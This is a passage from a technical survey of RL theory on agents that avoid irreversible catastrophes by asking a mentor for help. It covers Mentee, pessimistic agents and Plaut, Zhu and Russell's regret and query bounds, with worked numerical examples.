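Cohen, Catt and Hutter proposed an agent called Mentee in response to their own destruction theorems. Like Inq, it explores more often when it expects to learn more, but the mentor chooses the exploratory actions. Mentee otherwise follows its own plan. Its expected information gain eventually runs out, so it no longer has a reason to defer to the mentor. The guarantee is only that Mentee's value approaches at least the value of the mentor's policy. In a simple environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than existing asymptotically optimal agents and better than its mentor.

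In 2020, Cohen and Hutter introduced an agent that plans pessimistically. It considers a set of the most probable environments and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. A parameter determines how many environments it considers. In the room with the chair and the button, where BayesExp presses the button, the pessimistic agent stays in the chair. It values the button at 0 because the button leads to Hell in at least one of the environments it considers.

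Pessimism alone would also stop the agent from pulling a harmless lever that might yield more reward than its job, since in the worst case the lever yields none. The agent therefore sometimes defers to a mentor, whose actions supply the missing data. Cohen and Hutter proved that, in the limit, the agent's value is at least the mentor's and the probability of deferring goes to zero. Under an assumption about its class of environments, a sufficiently pessimistic agent also has a high probability of never causing any kind of event that hasn't happened before. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* continues this approach.

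Plaut and colleagues point out that the reward guarantees in this line of work measure the agent's performance from whatever state its own errors have led to, so an agent in Hell satisfies them. These agents' protection comes instead from the way they explore and, for the pessimistic agent, from the separate theorem about unprecedented events.

### How often an agent has to ask

Kosoy's agent and the two agents above all calculate probabilities over a list of environments. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help*, looked for a method that does not. They knew of only two earlier theoretical treatments of irreversibility without Bayesian inference. In one, which has no regret bound, the agent infers from experience which steps are reversible. If one state always comes before another, the agent concludes that it cannot get back from the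 second to the first.

A method that Maillard and colleagues published in 2019 lets the agent ask for roll-outs, which are demonstrations that continue from its current state. Its regret bound contains a quantity γ* that depends on the MDP and roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, both the regret and the number of roll-outs are linear in the length of the run. The method requires a finite number of states.

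Plaut, Zhu and Russell first studied a simpler problem in which the agent only has to survive. At each of T steps, the agent sees a state and either acts or asks a mentor who knows the best action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, which the agent never observes. The chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these probabilities over the T steps. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's.

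Their first theorem shows that for any algorithm that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps, the worst-case expected regret tends to 1. This means that in some environments the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

To prove this, they draw states at random from the interval between 0 and 1 and divide the interval into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is always safe. The other is safe at the edges and becomes more dangerous towards the middle, where the risk reaches L/2 divided by the number of sections. L limits how quickly risk can change with the state. Because both actions are safe at the edges, knowing which action is always safe in one section gives no information about which is always safe in the next.

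Suppose there are 30,000 sections, L = 1, and the agent makes 1,000 requests in a million steps. It learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest, so it is wrong about 480,000 times. A wrong action is fatal once in 120,000 times on average, so the agent survives all million steps with a probability of about 2 per cent. The number of sections has to lie between the number of requests and the number of steps. With a million sections, a wrong action would so rarely be fatal that even an agent that was always wrong would survive with a probability of at least about 60 per cent.

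The construction needs a mentor with a highly complex policy, whose choice in each section is unrelated to its choices elsewhere. The VC dimension, a standard measure of this complexity, is the largest number of states for which a class of policies contains every possible combination of two actions. Here it equals the number of sections. If the VC dimension stays bounded as T grows, both the regret and the share of steps with a request for help go to zero under an algorithm by Plaut and colleagues. They left open whether a similar result was possible for total reward in MDPs with irreversible transitions.

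### Using advice in similar states

Their 2025 paper answers this question for MDPs with infinitely many states. The agent gets no resets, may be unable to return from some states, and does not observe its rewards. When it asks for help, the mentor shows the action it would take in the current state. Regret is the difference between the mentor's expected total reward and the agent's when both start from the same state. The mentor need not be optimal.

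If a state never recurs, the agent can only use past advice by applying it to similar states. Plaut and colleagues represent states as points in n-dimensional space and assume what they call local generalisation:

$$\left\|P\big(s,\pi^m(s)\big)-P\big(s,\pi^m(s')\big)\right\|_{TV}\leq L\,\|s-s'\| .$$

Here $\pi^m(s)$ is the mentor's action in state s, and P gives the probabilities of the next state. Under the inequality, if the agent is in s but applies the advice it received in s′, these probabilities change by at most L times the distance between the two states.

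For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably calls for the same treatment as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, describing the spot by its size alone would violate the assumption. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description would place the two spots further apart. The agent must be able to measure how far its current state is from the states it has asked about, but it does not need the description or the value of L. Some such assumption is necessary, because without one, even a simple mentor policy is not enough to make catastrophe avoidable.

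### From prediction to survival to reward

The algorithm starts from an easier task, predicting the mentor's actions when the mentor reveals the correct action after each prediction. Suppose the mentor follows one of 1,024 known policies. If the agent predicts whatever the majority of the remaining policies would do, each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of them, so the agent is wrong at most ten times.

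In the first of three reductions, the agent asks the mentor at random steps, k times on average, and ignores the other steps. It may repeat a mistake many times before a request reveals it, so the bound on the number of wrong predictions grows by a factor of T/k.

The second reduction makes these mistakes less dangerous. Before taking a predicted action, the agent checks its earlier requests for help in unfamiliar states. If the mentor took the same action in one of those states within a distance τ of the present one, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it asks for help and does what the mentor does. A wrong prediction that passes the check adds at most Lτ to the probability of disaster, because the mentor has taken the same action nearby. The total added risk is therefore at most Lτ times the number of wrong predictions. The check requires roughly $1/\tau^n$ extra requests to cover the space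 with examples.

Take the 1,024 policies again, with two actions, states between 0 and 1, and L = 1. The parameters that Plaut and colleagues recommend give the following bounds:

| Steps | Distance τ | Random requests | Wrong predictions | Total added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 1/10,000 | 1 million | 1,000 | 10 per cent |
| 10¹² | 1/1,000,000 | 1 billion | 10,000 | 1 per cent |

In the longer run, the agent may make ten times as many mistakes, but each is at most a hundredth as dangerous. Its requests for help fall from 1 per cent of steps to 0.1 per cent.

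For total reward, the added risk itself must go to zero, because an agent with a constant 5 per cent chance of ending in Hell would have an expected regret of about 0.05T, which is linear. The third reduction turns a bound R on the total added risk into a bound of (T+1)R on regret, without changing the algorithm.

The agent sees no rewards, so its behaviour cannot depend on which outcomes count as disasters. The bound on added risk therefore holds for every definition of disaster at once, whether disaster means entering Hell or leaving any chosen set of states. This implies that at any step, the agent's probability of being in a given set of states differs from the mentor's by at most about R. The agent therefore loses at most R in reward per step by being in worse states, or TR in all, and at most another R by choosing worse actions in the states it visits. For the run of 10⁸ steps in the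 table, the regret is at most about 10 per cent of the highest possible reward.

### The main theorem and the number of dimensions

In general, the regret and the number of requests are at most of order

$$L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T+\frac1\sigma\right)
\quad\text{and}\quad
T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d+\frac1\sigma+\mathbb{E}[\text{diam}^n]\right),$$

where d is the VC dimension of the class of policies and diam is the greatest distance between any two states the agent visits. The number σ measures how widely the next state is spread out. No set of states may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed distribution.

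This condition matters for policies with sharp boundaries. Suppose the mentor takes one action below an unknown cut-off and another above it. The VC dimension is only 1, but an opponent who chose the states could keep the agent guessing forever by always picking one from the shrinking interval where the cut-off might still be. States that are spread out rarely fall into so narrow an interval. The theorem also holds without any spread, and without the 1/σ terms, if d is the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that limits how many mistakes such an opponent can force. For 1,024 policies, the Littlestone dimension is at most 10.

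Both bounds are sublinear for every n, but the exponent quickly approaches 1. The following figures leave out constants and logarithms:

| Dimensions n | Exponent | Share of steps with a request, T = 1 million | Steps until the share falls to 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3 per cent | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10 per cent | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 11/12 | 32 per cent | 10¹² |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53 per cent | 10²² |

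A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so an agent that used one to describe its state would in practice never stop asking for help. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" for large n. The exponent comes from covering the space with examples, and irreversibility does not make it worse. Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent for regret in 2012, for infinite MDPs in which every error is recoverable and the agent has no mentor.

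The algorithm needs to know T in advance to choose τ and k. Plaut and colleagues write that this requirement can be removed with a standard doubling trick, in which the agent assumes a short run and starts again with twice the length whenever it reaches the end. This works for quantities that may grow with T, but it seems doubtful for a risk that has to vanish. In the one-dimensional example, a first phase of 10⁸ steps has a risk bound of 10 per cent, and nothing the agent does later can reduce it. The bounds for all phases add up to about 63 per cent, which would allow linear regret. Kosoy states that her algorithm has the corresponding limitation, since its parameters depend on the discount factor.

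### What each method asks of the mentor

| Method | Requirements on the mentor | Requests | Performance relative to the mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, 2019 | never does lasting damage, sometimes takes the best action | order of $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ | approaches the optimum, even if the mentor is far below it |
| Mentee | none, but a poor mentor means a weak guarantee | increasingly rare | at least as good in the limit, sometimes better |
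| Pessimistic agent | same as for Mentee | probability goes to zero | at least as good in the limit |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | follows a policy from a known, simple class, and its advice carries over to similar states | order of $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ | nearly as good over the whole run |

Kosoy's mentor has to know which actions do lasting damage, but can be ignorant about everything else. The agent learns which safe actions give the most reward by observing the results of its own actions. The mentor in the 2025 theorem may even be reckless, in which case the agent will be nearly as reckless. That agent learns only by imitation, so it cannot deliberately improve on its mentor. If the mentor enters Hell, following it there adds nothing to the agent's regret.

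The bound in Kosoy's theorem contains the number of hypotheses, the number of actions, p and $\bar t$, but not the number of states. Plaut and colleagues nevertheless say that both this bound and that of Maillard and colleagues grow linearly with the number of states. A more serious limitation of Kosoy's result is her restriction to finitely many hypotheses, which makes the posterior computable, but a short list may not contain the true environment. The 2025 algorithm needs no list of environments, but it must be given the class of policies that contains the mentor's policy.

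### Training in a laboratory first

Plaut and colleagues argue that an agent would still need help even if it first trained in a laboratory or a simulator, where its mistakes do no lasting harm, and was released only once it had learned enough. A sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations that its training did not include, and trained models often behave unpredictably in them. Kosoy makes a similar point about spacecraft and surgery, where a simulation may not reflect all the details of the physical world.

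The argument seems sound, but it does not show that laboratory training is of little use. In high dimensions, most requests for help serve to cover the state space with examples, and many of those examples could come from a laboratory. Plaut and colleagues themselves expect that an initial dataset could improve their bounds significantly.

The argument also assumes that the mentor will know what to do in a situation that is new to the agent. This is plausible for a surgeon who supervises a machine, but less plausible if the situation is new to everyone. The theorem still holds when the mentor has to guess, but it only guarantees that the agent will do about as well as the mentor.

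The agent must also recognize when a situation is unfamiliar. The theorem assumes that the agent can measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar inputs perfectly. Plaut and colleagues call such detection a major open problem. An agent that wrongly judged a dangerous state to be familiar would act without asking for help, and the bound on added risk would no longer apply.

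They also note that their agent cannot learn from near misses. A person who survives a bad case of food poisoning is more careful about food afterwards, without consulting anyone, but the agent learns only from what the mentor shows it.
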